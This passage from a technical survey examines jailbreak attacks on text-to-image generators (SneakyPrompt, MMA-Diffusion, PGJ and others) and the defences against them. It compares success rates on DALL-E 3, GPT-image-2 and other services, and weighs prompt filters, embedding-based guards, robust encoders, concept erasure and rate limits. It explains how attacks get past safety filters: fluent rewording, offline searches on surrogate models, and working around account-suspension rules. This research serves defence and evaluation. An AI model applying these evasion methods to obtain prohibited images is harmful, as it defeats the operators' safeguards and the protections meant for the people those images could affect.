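Nearly all of the loss came from two of the four categories. For sexual content, the rate fell from 68 percent to 47 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 51 percent on FLUX, while for violence it stayed at about 90 percent throughout. If text encoders were the main obstacle, the loss would probably be more even across categories. A generator trained on fewer sexual images would show this pattern whichever text encoder it used.

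### Commercial services

Several teams have tested older attacks on commercial generators when introducing new ones. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PGJ and compared it with four earlier methods on 100 source prompts. Each method's prompts have the same perplexity for every service in the results, so the team must have used one set of prompts per method on all the services. SneakyPrompt's search therefore received no feedback from most or all of these services.

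| Attack | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | CogView3 | Hunyuan | Tongyi Wanxiang | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 94% | 6,474 |
| SneakyPrompt | 47% | 24% | 49% | 53% | 52% | 882 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 19% | 14% | 42% | 86% | 93% | 33,989 |
| DACA | 30% | 84% | 82% | 2% | 98% | 36 |
| PGJ | 89% | 72% | 93% | 100% | 95% | 185 |

These percentages, which Huang and colleagues call attack success rates, are the share of prompts that got past the service's detector, regardless of what the picture showed. The table does not include the unaltered source prompts, so readers cannot tell how much of a 94 percent pass rate is due to the attack. Every method scored 100 percent on Stable Diffusion XL, the sixth generator, because it blocked no prompts.

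DACA scored 2 percent on Hunyuan because its prompts were too long. DACA has a language model rewrite the prompt at great length, and Hunyuan accepts only 256 tokens. Such a table is therefore not a reliable ranking of how well meanings transfer.

On GPT-image-2, a 2026 generator from OpenAI, passing a detector did not mean obtaining the picture. Li and colleagues don't state how many prompts they tried on it, but every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/45, which implies 45 prompts.

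| Attack | Passed | MHSC, one picture | Q16, one picture | MHSC, any of four | Q16, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 0% | 13.33% | 13.33% | 33.33% |
| DACA | 93.33% | 0% | 2.22% | 2.22% | 13.33% |
| SneakyPrompt | 82.22% | 8.89% | 4.44% | 11.11% | 33.33% |
| PGJ | 77.78% | 2.22% | 4.44% | 20.00% | 22.22% |
| Li and colleagues' own | 93.33% | 22.22% | 22.22% | 26.67% | 40.00% |

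All 45 of MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed, but MHSC flagged none of the first pictures and Q16 flagged six. With so few prompts, zero flagged pictures is compatible with a real success rate of up to about 7 percent, and six with a rate of about 5 to 27 percent. The two detectors may disagree about little more than a handful of borderline pictures.

The columns for four pictures call for even more caution. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless picture in ten, the chance of at least one false alarm among four pictures would be $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34 percent. MMA-Diffusion scored 33.33 percent under Q16, about the same as an attack that never worked would score with such a detector. Testing harmless prompts would have shown the false alarm rate, but the comparison doesn't include any.

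The older attacks score lower when people judge the results. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) first reproduced SneakyPrompt and PGJ on older models that they ran themselves. The attacks succeeded 100 and 96 percent of the time, respectively, by their own measures. On DALL-E 3, both scored zero under human review. The SneakyPrompt test on DALL-E 3 drew on the attack's original collection of about 200 prompts. If the researchers tried all of them, zero successes would make a true success rate above 1.5 percent unlikely.

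Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested 2,048 prompts from another attack, DREAM, whose developers had optimised them on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with various filters and published them. An automatic judge rated 0.8 percent successful on DALL-E 3 and none on GPT-image-2. This is a direct test of finished prompts on systems they were not optimised on, and it is larger than any of the others.

Kharlapenko and colleagues' own method sometimes got past the same services. Human reviewers confirmed that it produced violating pictures for 13.33 percent of its prompts on DALL-E 3 and 3.27 percent on GPT-image-2. But it used thousands of queries to each target, so it is an alternative to transfer rather than an example of it.

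### From one filter to another

An attacker who sends nothing to the target must also guess how its filter will respond. Li and colleagues tuned one set of prompts on a surrogate text classifier, another on a surrogate language-model filter, and a third on both together. They tested each set on two filters not used in the tuning.

| Surrogate filter | Passed a text classifier | Passed ShieldGemma |
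|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 80.00% | 10.67% |
| Language model | 66.00% | 43.33% |
| Both | 75.33% | 49.33% |

Prompts tuned on the classifier did well against a second classifier but almost always failed against ShieldGemma. Prompts tuned on the language model also passed the second classifier more often than ShieldGemma, even though ShieldGemma is itself a language model. Li and colleagues describe this as the mirror image of the first case, but their results don't support that. ShieldGemma is harder to pass, and a prompt that passes a strict filter will often pass a lenient one of a different design.

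Averaged over the six combinations of filter and generator, using both surrogates raised the pass rate to 62.33 percent, from 54.67 percent with the language model alone. But it did not raise the average success rate at producing restricted pictures. Measured with MHSC over four pictures, this was 29.22 percent with both surrogates and 29.67 percent with the language model alone. The additional prompts that passed apparently no longer produced restricted pictures.

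Transfer can fail simply because the same kind of filter is set more strictly. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two language models to write attack prompts for a FLUX.2 generator behind OpenAI's moderation service, whose blocking threshold they could adjust. At a permissive threshold, 8.3 and 13.0 percent of the resulting pictures counted as violations. At a strict threshold, none did. Because only the filter's threshold changed, this is the best-controlled result on newer systems. A sharp drop in attack success on a commercial service therefore doesn't prove that the service's text encoder differs from the surrogate.

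### What newer designs change

Many generators released since the first attacks use T5 or a language model to encode the prompt, some combine several encoders, some rewrite the prompt first, and some have no separate text encoder. The tests above were run on whole systems, and none changed one of these features while keeping the rest of the generator the same, so how much each feature affects an attack's success is still conjecture.

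If a string resembles "cat" only because of how CLIP embeds its fragments, there is no particular reason to expect the same resemblance in T5, whereas "a small whiskered pet" has much the same meaning in both. MMA-Diffusion's decline on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the modest decline of fluent prompts on FLUX are consistent with this explanation. But these generators also differ from the older ones in training data, size and architecture, which could also contribute to the declines.

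Using a language model as the text encoder could weaken token-level attacks and help fluent ones. A language model should extract less meaning from a nonsense string than CLIP does, but it should also be better at working out what an indirect description refers to.

With several encoders, a prompt tuned on one of them has to compete with what the others make of it. Suppose that a generator places the vectors from its encoders end to end, all with the same length. The cosine between two prompts in the combined vector is then the average of their cosines in the separate encoders:

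$$\cos_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos_i .$$

If an adversarial prompt has a cosine of 0.9 with its target in the encoder it was built for and 0.3 in every other, the combined cosine is 0.6 with two encoders and 0.5 with three. MMA-Diffusion's results also fall as the number of encoders rises, from one in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to two in XL and three in 3.5. This agreement is suggestive at best, because a real generator learns how much weight to give each encoder, and three results in the expected order could easily have another cause.

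Stable Diffusion 3.5 would allow a much better test, because it can work with any subset of its text encoders. Researchers could run the same adversarial prompts with all three encoders, then without T5, and then with CLIP ViT-L alone. If the prompts succeeded again once the other encoders were removed, those encoders would be the cause of the decline. Otherwise, the cause would lie in the rest of the generator.

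Prompt rewriting puts a language model $R$ in front of the text encoder, so the generator draws $G(E(R(p)),z)$ instead of $G(E(p),z)$. A tuned token affects the picture only if the rewriter copies it or changes its output in response. Yang and colleagues remark that DALL-E 3's rewriting makes transfer harder, which is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. The rewriter might also help an attacker by turning a hint into a full description. For example, given "a photo of knife tongue pied chihuahua terrier", a language model could well write a paragraph about a dog.

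Huang and colleagues reported that between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, SneakyPrompt's pass rate fell from 47 to 24 percent, MMA-Diffusion's stayed at 59 percent, and DACA's rose from 30 to 84 percent. These figures are also inconclusive, because they are rates of passing a detector, while rewriting should mainly affect what the picture shows.

In natively multimodal generators, such as OpenAI's GPT Image series, one model handles both language and images. The attacker has no separate text encoder to imitate, so a surrogate CLIP can only approximate the general association between words and images. MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced harmless images on GPT-image-2, as one would expect if the strings did not keep their intended meaning on that model.

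The empty results for restricted subjects could also come from a generator that associates the strings with those subjects but has been trained not to draw them. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, current commercial systems combine prompt classifiers and image moderation with generators trained to avoid prohibited content. A test with a harmless subject would distinguish safety training from a failure to transfer. If strings tuned to evoke a clock tower produced clock towers on GPT-image-2, the association would have survived, and the empty results would be due to safety training.

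### The shift to fluent prompts

Newer attacks mostly use ordinary sentences, reworded by a language model. They either drop the surrogate text encoder, on which QF-Attack and MMP-Attack were entirely based, or use it for one of several scores. PGJ doesn't use one. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP to compare pictures with the source prompt and to help predict which candidate prompts will work, while Li and colleagues use it to check that a candidate has kept its meaning.

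Attackers changed to fluent prompts partly because they transfer better. A plain sentence has roughly the same meaning for every competent encoder, so the attacker no longer depends on two networks sharing the same quirks. Fluent prompts are also faster to produce. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, PGJ took 5.5 seconds per prompt, SneakyPrompt more than four and a half minutes, and MMA-Diffusion about half an hour. Fluent prompts are less conspicuous too, with perplexities in the tens or hundreds, compared with tens of thousands for Ring-A-Bell's prompts.

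Fluency doesn't completely hide a prompt's intent. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to detect harmful requests, it missed 12.2 percent of their original prompts and 43.8 percent of the reworded ones, so it still caught more than half of the reworded prompts. Fluent prompts can also fail to produce the intended image. PGJ had only one success out of 45 under MHSC on GPT-image-2.

The fluent attacks are less informative about text encoders than the older ones, because a generator is supposed to produce a cat when given a roundabout description of one. When "mowwly" produces a cat, something odd has happened inside the encoder.

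### Why the same attack gets such different scores

SneakyPrompt has gone through more retests than most attacks, and its published results range from zero to near-total success.

| Source | Target | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Stable Diffusion with a text classifier | Prompts that pass | 78.84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same classifier | Prompts that pass | 67% |
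| Li and colleagues | Any of three generators with another text classifier | Prompts that pass | 33.33% |
| Original paper | DALL-E 2 | Prompts that pass | 57.15% |
| Huang and colleagues | DALL-E 2 | Prompts that pass | 47% |
| Huang and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | Prompts that pass | 24% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | Violations confirmed by people | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-image-2 | Prompts that pass | 82.22% |
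| Li and colleagues | GPT-image-2 | One picture flagged by MHSC | 8.89% |

Zhang and colleagues' figure is the closest to the original for the same target. They kept the same classifier and reported query counts for each defence, so the search evidently had feedback from the target. Li and colleagues kept the original limit of 60 queries but ran the search against Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, which examines pictures. They then tested the prompts on text filters that had not been used in the search. Their rate of 33 percent is a fair measure of transfer, but it is a poor guide to how well SneakyPrompt works when it has access to its target.

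The choice of filter can matter more than the choice of attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 8 percent of MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed a text classifier and 94 percent passed an image classifier. 8 percent of PGJ's prompts also passed that text classifier, but 60.67 percent passed the text classifier that Li and colleagues used.

Filters also explain most of the apparent drop in MMA-Diffusion's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its developers reported success for 83.37 percent of prompts when generating four pictures for each, while Li and colleagues measured 30.67 percent with ShieldGemma in place. But 46 of the 48 prompts that passed ShieldGemma succeeded, so the attack on the generator itself worked at least as well as before.

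Bypass rates depend on the topics in the prompt set. In a larger test of PGJ on DALL-E 2, with 200 prompts on each of five topics, Huang and colleagues got past the detector with 57 percent of the pornographic prompts and at least 98 percent of the prompts on each other topic. A set with equal shares of all five topics therefore gives a much higher average than one that consists mainly of adult content, like Li and colleagues' set. Both averages are valid, but the difference between them reflects the topics in each set.

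Automatic detectors also introduce errors. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people label about 1,300 generated pictures and checked several common detectors against the labels. For nudity on DALL-E 3, only 27 percent of the pictures that Q16 flagged were violations according to the human labels. NudeNet's flags were correct 67 percent of the time, but it found only 8 percent of the real violations. Q16 would therefore make an attack look far too successful, while NudeNet would miss most of its successes. On pictures from GPT-image-2, Q16 instead undercounted violations, missing 81 percent of them even though 80 percent of its flags were correct, so a single correction factor for each detector won't work across models.

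The human labels are open to dispute. The reviewers were on the team that wrote the paper, and they counted only explicit violations, leaving out borderline pictures that another team might have included. Agreement among the reviewers was moderate on nudity and lower on hate, suicide and self-injury.

Perplexity varies just as much, though it seems a more mechanical measure. Ring-A-Bell's prompts average 33,989 in Huang and colleagues' comparison but 4,736 in *Erased but Exploitable*. Both averages indicate gibberish, but a filter with a limit of 10,000 would block a prompt at the first average and allow one at the second.

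Every retest in the table comes from a team with its own new attack, and in each case the new attack did best overall. This could happen without any dishonesty, because researchers know their own method's settings well and usually run the others with the defaults or whatever parts are available. Kharlapenko and colleagues call their reproductions best effort, and they tested one rival, GhostPrompt, without its core optimisation loop. Its score of zero on DALL-E 3 is therefore weak evidence about the full method. Their zeros for SneakyPrompt and PGJ deserve more weight, because they had first matched the published results on local models to within a few points. Li and colleagues also note that MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt had an advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes the decline they measured on newer generators more credible than their ranking of the attacks.

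## Defences and how well they hold

An operator can interrupt an attack at several points between the typed prompt and the finished picture. Almost every defence also refuses or spoils some harmless requests, so a high catch rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. In the most informative tests, called adaptive tests, the attacker knows the defence and searches for prompts that defeat it. Many published tests instead reuse prompts that predate the defence, which makes it look stronger than it is.

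### Checks on the wording

The simplest defence is to refuse prompts that do not look like ordinary language. In 2023 the SneakyPrompt team proposed rejecting any word that appears in no dictionary, and said no existing filter did this. Such a rule would block made-up words like "mowwly". A spelling checker flagged four in five of RIATIG's prompts. A perplexity limit applies to the whole sentence. A limit of 1,000 would refuse the typical prompt from MMA-Diffusion or Ring-A-Bell, going by the averages in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

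The same limit would allow the typical PGJ prompt. A check for misspellings or improbable strings would miss a fluent prompt, which has neither. SneakyPrompt worked almost as well with common English words alone. Peng and colleagues, who consider invented words easy to detect, have a language model write their prompts.

Filters that check a prompt's form, such as its spelling or perplexity, also refuse harmless prompts that contain typing errors, brand names or strings of style keywords. A gibberish detector flagged about half of the user-written prompts in I2P. The evidence comes from studies of attacks, so it doesn't show how many customers these filters would turn away on a real service.

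The SneakyPrompt team also suggested comparing each token's embedding with those of the forbidden terms, because a whole-sentence embedding lets harmless words dilute a suspicious one. They expected this to block their attack but did not test it. A token-level check would probably catch "mowwly", but it misses meaning that arises only from a combination of words, as with "glucose" in a sentence about a pet.

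Text classifiers and language-model guards classify prompts by meaning. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) asked a seven-billion-parameter language model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. It classified 75 percent of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones named the forbidden concept, 76 percent when they used a synonym, and 87 percent when they contained an adversarial string. Half of the prompts in each test set were harmless, so guessing would score 50 percent. The model may have done best on the adversarial set because strange strings look suspicious. It took 0.38 seconds per prompt.

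*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared commercial and open text filters on one large collection of prompts. OpenAI's moderation service refused 0.1 percent of the harmless prompts but caught only 30 percent of the restricted ones. An open classifier caught 73 percent but refused 35 percent of the harmless prompts, which would make it unusable on most services. OpenAI's catch rate was low mainly because close to half of the restricted prompts came from I2P, whose prompts rarely name the content they lead to. The service caught no more than 6 percent of those, but 61 to 70 percent of the adversarial prompts in the collection.

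Wang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from photograph captions and removed every caption that contained a sensitive word. Real customers use such words in harmless requests, like "photo shoot" or "blood orange", so the false-alarm rates would probably be higher in practice.

### Filters that read the generator's own embedding

The operator can narrow the gap between filter and generator by running the filter on the vectors that the generator receives. If the vector for "mowwly" lies near the vector for "cat", the filter can then use that resemblance too.

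*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter against different kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of 100 prompts that passed each filter. The last column is for prompts that a language model had reworded in ordinary English.

| Filter | Unaltered | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
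| Keyword list | 31% | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| Text embedding | 10% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Image embedding | 18% | 29% | 26% | 59% |

MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed the text-embedding filter less often than unaltered prompts did. The attack matches the embedding of a forbidden prompt, and the filter checks for that match. Rewording helped because it changes the embedding as well as the words, but the filter still blocked three in four reworded prompts. These rates measure only whether prompts passed the filter, not whether they produced the intended picture.

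Latent Guard turns the old word list into a list of embeddings. Suppose the list contains "cat". In training, a language model writes prompts that include a cat, such as "a cat sleeps beside a clock tower", and a matching version without one, such as "a bicycle stands beside a clock tower". A small network on top of the unchanged CLIP text encoder learns to place the first prompt near "cat" and the second far from it. The network uses cross-attention, with the listed concept as the query and the prompt's tokens as keys and values, so it can give most of its weight to the token for the cat and little to the tower. For a prompt $p$ and a list $C$, the filter blocks if

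$$\max_{c \in C}\ \cos(h_c,\ h_{p,c}) > t,$$

where $h_c$ is the embedding of the concept, $h_{p,c}$ the embedding of the prompt as seen from that concept, and $t$ a threshold. This addresses the problem that MMP-Attack's developers found in CLIP's text space, where sentences cluster by template more than by subject.

The filter worked much better when its training included harmless counterparts to the unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues measured the chance that the filter rates a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, for which guessing gives 0.5. When unsafe prompts used synonyms, the full method reached 0.914, compared with 0.607 when the harmless counterparts were left out of training.

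Latent Guard, which checks prompts against a list of forbidden concepts, classified 87 percent of prompts correctly when the concept appeared by name and 83 percent when a synonym or an adversarial string replaced it. A plain word list classified 81 percent correctly when the concept was named, but only 55 percent with synonyms and 59 percent with adversarial strings. Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, and the operator can add concepts without retraining it. But the test was not adaptive, because Liu and colleagues optimised the adversarial strings only against CLIP's text encoder and not against the network they had added to it.

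For *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on MMA-Diffusion, trained a language model to translate a prompt's embedding back into words. They used ten million captions, without labelling any as harmful. GuardT2I checks the translation for words on a short banned list. If an operator banned "cat", for example, it would reject a prompt containing "mowwly" if that word was translated as "cat". It also compares the translation with the original prompt. In the published examples, five harmless captions came back almost unchanged, with similarities of 0.90 to 1.00, while seven adversarial prompts scored 0.01 to 0.37.

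The second check is effective against nonsense strings, because they work by meaning something other than what they appear to say. It is much less effective against fluent prompts. "A small whiskered pet on a windowsill" would come back as similar text that contains no listed word. The results fit this explanation fairly well. GuardT2I refused 6.6 percent of harmless prompts when set to catch 95 percent of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, and 35 percent when set to catch 95 percent of the human-written I2P prompts. The exception is P4D, which also relies on automatic search but for which the figure was 42 percent.

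Yang and colleagues then attacked their own filter, GuardT2I. They added a term to MMA-Diffusion's objective that rewards similarity between prompt and translation, and varied its weight on 100 source prompts. As the weight rose, the share of prompts that passed the filter went from 33 to 71 percent, while the share of passing prompts that produced restricted pictures fell from 36 to 13 percent. The overall success rate, which is the product of the two shares, peaked at 16 percent. Passing the filter clearly conflicts with producing restricted pictures, but doubling the length of the search raised the best overall rate to 24 percent. The added term also did not account for the word list, and an attack that targeted both checks might do better still.

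Wang and colleagues, who built AEIOU, argue that both filters start too late. By the time CLIP produces its final embedding, it has mixed signs of forbidden content with everything else in the sentence. AEIOU instead reads the encoder's attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that gather information from the tokens. For each head, it finds the direction $u$ that best separates restricted from harmless prompts. A new prompt's score is the average, over all heads, of how far the head's output $c$ extends in that direction:

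$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_k \cdot u_k}{\|u_k\|}.$$

The comparison also retested the two earlier filters.

| Filter | Restricted prompts caught | Harmless prompts refused | MMA-Diffusion caught | SneakyPrompt caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 83.7% | 88.4% |
| AEIOU | 98.3% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

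AEIOU had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same collections as the test prompts. All the harmless prompts were captions from COCO, while many restricted ones came from a website for image prompts. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising the difference in style, which would help explain why AEIOU reached 96 percent accuracy after only ten training examples. Style cannot be the whole explanation, since AEIOU also caught 99.8 percent of restricted prompts taken from another collection of captions. A test with harmless prompts from the image-prompt website would show how much style contributed.

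The adaptive tests are more convincing. Three people judged the pictures from 100 source prompts. SneakyPrompt succeeded 46 times against a simple word filter and never against AEIOU, though zero successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 3 percent. A version of MMA-Diffusion that had a copy of the encoder and could optimise against AEIOU's score succeeded 28 times, down from 75. After Wang and colleagues added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data with extra weight, successes fell to 6. An operator can repeat this step as new attacks appear, but must find the new prompts first each time.

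Embedding filters also have to match the generator's text encoders. A filter on CLIP alone would lack some of the information that Stable Diffusion 3.5 gets from T5. Wang and colleagues ran AEIOU separately on CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5, and it worked about equally well on each.

### Training the encoder to resist small changes

The defences so far try to recognise bad prompts. An encoder that barely reacted to stray characters would make attacks such as QF-Attack harmless without refusing any prompts. Zhang and colleagues found in a 2024 survey that few defences dealt with ungrammatical prompts and small errors. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues addressed this gap in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks on itself.

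Let $f_0$ be the original CLIP text encoder, which stays fixed, and $f_\theta$ the copy in training. For captions $S_i$, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i\ \max_{S'}\ \big\| f_0(S_i) - f_\theta(S') \big\|^2,$$

where $S'$ ranges over versions of $S_i$ that differ by at most $k$ inserted, deleted or replaced characters. The inner maximum is an attacker's best typo, and the outer minimum trains the copy to embed that typo where the original encoder put the clean caption. Because the target is the original embedding, an existing generator can use the new encoder without retraining.

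Finding the worst typo exactly would take too long, so the training uses a quick approximation with $k = 1$:

1. It places a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest.
2. It tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the worst.
3. It updates the encoder on the resulting caption.

The typo must not create a new English word. Otherwise the method would teach the encoder to treat "a grizzly beer" as "a grizzly bear", when it ought to distinguish them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the rule's effect on ordinary accuracy by having CLIP classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set. Training without the rule lowered accuracy from 74.7 percent to 65.5 percent, while training with it lowered accuracy only to 72.6 percent.

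The tests on generated pictures used an attack like QF-Attack on each generator's encoder, choosing the typos that moved the embedding furthest. The attack ran on whichever encoder was in use, so it adapted to the defence. The table gives the average CLIP score between the original COCO caption and the picture.

| Changed characters | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, robust encoder | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, robust encoders |
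|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.225 |

With two changed characters, the robust encoder reduced the loss on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by about a third, from 0.085 to 0.058. The embeddings improved far more than the pictures, with the cosine similarity between the clean and altered captions rising from 0.33 to 0.73. This is further evidence that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what the generator draws. With four changed characters, many pictures generated with the robust encoder had probably still lost their subject.

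The defence lowered CLIP scores for harmless prompts only slightly, by 0.005 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.001 on XL. Replacing only the text encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.4 to 73.4 percent for CLIP ViT-L/14 and by 0.2 and 1.5 points for two larger models.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not study attacks that replace or add whole tokens, because such changes often alter a sentence's meaning. Their results therefore do not apply to MMA-Diffusion, MMP-Attack or SneakyPrompt. This kind of training cannot defend against fluent prompts, since an encoder is supposed to understand a roundabout description of a cat. It also keeps clean captions close to their original embeddings, so the public CLIP remains a good surrogate for ordinary words.

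An automatic search recovered 46 percent of a caption's words from the robust ViT-L/14 encoder's embedding, compared with 34 percent from the original's. A filter such as GuardT2I, which translates embeddings back into text, might therefore work better on a robust encoder, but neither paper tests this combination.

### Removing a concept from the generator

If a generator could not draw a subject, no prompt would produce it. A developer can try to achieve this by leaving the subject out of the training pictures, as Stability AI did with harmful content for Stable Diffusion 2.1, according to Jiang and colleagues, but this requires retraining the whole model. Other methods take less computation because they adjust only part of a finished generator. MACE changes the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, while SafeGen changes the self-attention layers, which relate parts of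 the picture to each other, so that restricted pictures turn into mosaics.

Removed concepts can return because the adjustment that removes them covers only some of the vectors that produce them. A generator trained to ignore the vector for "cat" may still draw a cat from other vectors. Even a generator that never learned a concept may be able to draw its parts. SneakyPrompt gives the example of a user who asks for red liquid instead of blood.

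Ring-A-Bell's results showed that prompts can bring back removed concepts, and Yang and colleagues found more cases when they compared GuardT2I with concept removal. They used prompts from SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded 29, 67 and 99 percent of the time, respectively, against Erased Stable Diffusion. Against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion in the comparison, the rates were 42, 81 and 97 percent. Against GuardT2I, set to refuse 5 percent of harmless prompts, they were about 10, 10 and 3 percent.

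The size of the problem is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues got only 10 successes in 100 from MMA-Diffusion against Erased Stable Diffusion. They used their own source prompts and human judges, while Yang and colleagues used prompts released by the attack's developers. Hsu and colleagues' 36 percent for Ring-A-Bell is also far below 99 percent. Some erased content returned in every test, but an operator could not estimate the risk from any one of them.

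Jiang and colleagues' results for MACE and SafeGen are less informative because they include only the average CLIP score between the picture and the forbidden prompt. For MACE, no attack scored noticeably higher than the unaltered prompts, and for SafeGen the largest gain was 0.012. This might mean that the concepts stayed removed, but an average over whole scenes cannot show whether a few pictures contained them.

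Yang and colleagues' measurements only partly support their claim that concept removal often harms ordinary pictures. Erased Stable Diffusion had a better FID (49.2) than the unaltered generator used with GuardT2I (52.1), and their CLIP scores were almost identical. Safe Latent Diffusion was slightly worse on both measures.

### Checking the finished picture

An image filter does not use the prompt, so it works the same way whether the user typed "cat", "mowwly" or a description of whiskers. It can stop attacks that nobody has published yet, and the operator does not have to adapt it when the generator gets a new text encoder.

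An image filter still has to recognise the prohibited content in a picture, and a detector that is unreliable for grading attacks, such as NudeNet, is just as unreliable as a filter. Each picture also starts from new random noise, so an attacker can run the same prompt again for another chance to pass the filter. In Jiang and colleagues' test, pictures from 59 percent of the reworded prompts passed the image filter, although some of those pictures may have been harmless.

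Image filters can only act after the system has generated the picture. Yang and colleagues measured 17.8 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an image and 0.13 seconds for its safety checker to run, compared with 0.06 seconds for GuardT2I, and conclude that GuardT2I responds 300 times faster. That ratio applies only to blocked prompts, because the system has to generate the picture for a harmless prompt anyway. The safety checker adds less than one percent to that time.

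### Limits on repeated queries

A service can cap requests per account or suspend accounts after repeated blocked prompts. These limits hinder attacks that learn from the target's responses, such as SneakyPrompt and RIATIG, which need tens or hundreds of queries per prompt.

Suppose a service suspends an account at the fifth block. If an attacker searches for a working prompt on the service itself, and each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the attacker has a 41 percent chance of success before losing the account. If the attacker searches offline first and arrives with prompts that each have an independent 50 percent chance of passing, the chance of success rises to 97 percent. The suspension rule limits how many finished prompts the attacker can try, but not the offline search that produced them.

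RIATIG got around DALL-E 2's credit limit by searching on a public re-creation of the model. A language model also produced the reworded prompts in Jiang and colleagues' table without querying the target.

Strict limits can get honest users suspended. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, someone who asks for 500 harmless pictures will be blocked about five times, enough for a suspension under the rule above. Attackers can open new accounts, though each one takes time or money.

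### Two filters in series

Commercial services use several of these defences at once. In 2024, Liu and colleagues described DALL-E 3 as combining word lists, a language model that processes the prompt, and an image classifier. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe a similar combination in services in 2026, along with safety training of the generator. Both descriptions come from outside the companies, and Liu and colleagues note that information about commercial safeguards is limited.

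Combining filters helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose an operator bans cats and attackers submit 1,000 adversarial prompts that would each produce a cat. A text filter misses 20 percent of the prompts, and an image filter would miss 30 percent of the resulting pictures. If the misses are independent, 60 prompts get past both filters (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3), or 6 percent.

Now suppose the prompts the text filter misses tend to produce unusual cats, which are also hard for the image filter to detect. The image filter misses 60 percent of those pictures, but its overall miss rate is still 30 percent.

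| | Image filter misses | Image filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter misses | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Text filter blocks | 180 | 620 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The second row shows what the image filter would have decided if the operator had generated those pictures. Twice as many cats now get through, although neither filter has become worse on its own. In general, if the filters miss shares $a$ and $b$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that passes both is

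$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Here the correlation is about 0.33. If the image filter missed everything that the text filter missed, all 200 of those prompts would get through.

Two filters produce more false alarms together when their errors are independent. If they wrongly refuse 1 and 2 percent of harmless requests independently, together they refuse 2.98 percent. If their wrongful refusals overlap completely, the total is only 2 percent. Even then, false alarms can outnumber the attacks stopped. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are attacks, two independent filters with these error rates would stop 94 attacks and about 2,980 harmless requests.

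Filters can make the same mistakes because they use the same encoder or learned from similar data. An attacker can also search for prompts that several filters miss. Peng and colleagues optimise their prompts against a text filter and an image checker together, which favours prompts that get past both (the top left cell of the table). Multiplying miss rates measured separately on old prompts will therefore underestimate how often such an attack succeeds.

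Two defences can also block more attacks together than they would if their effects were independent, since changing a prompt to deceive one may make it less effective against the other. Wang and colleagues tested AEIOU together with Erased Stable Diffusion. Alone, AEIOU reduced MMA-Diffusion's successes from 75 in 100 to 28, and Erased Stable Diffusion reduced them to 10. If the effects were independent, about four attacks would have succeeded against the pair, but none did. However, the attack was optimised only against the text encoder and AEIOU's score, so this result does not show how well the pair would hold against an attack that was also optimised against the altered generator.
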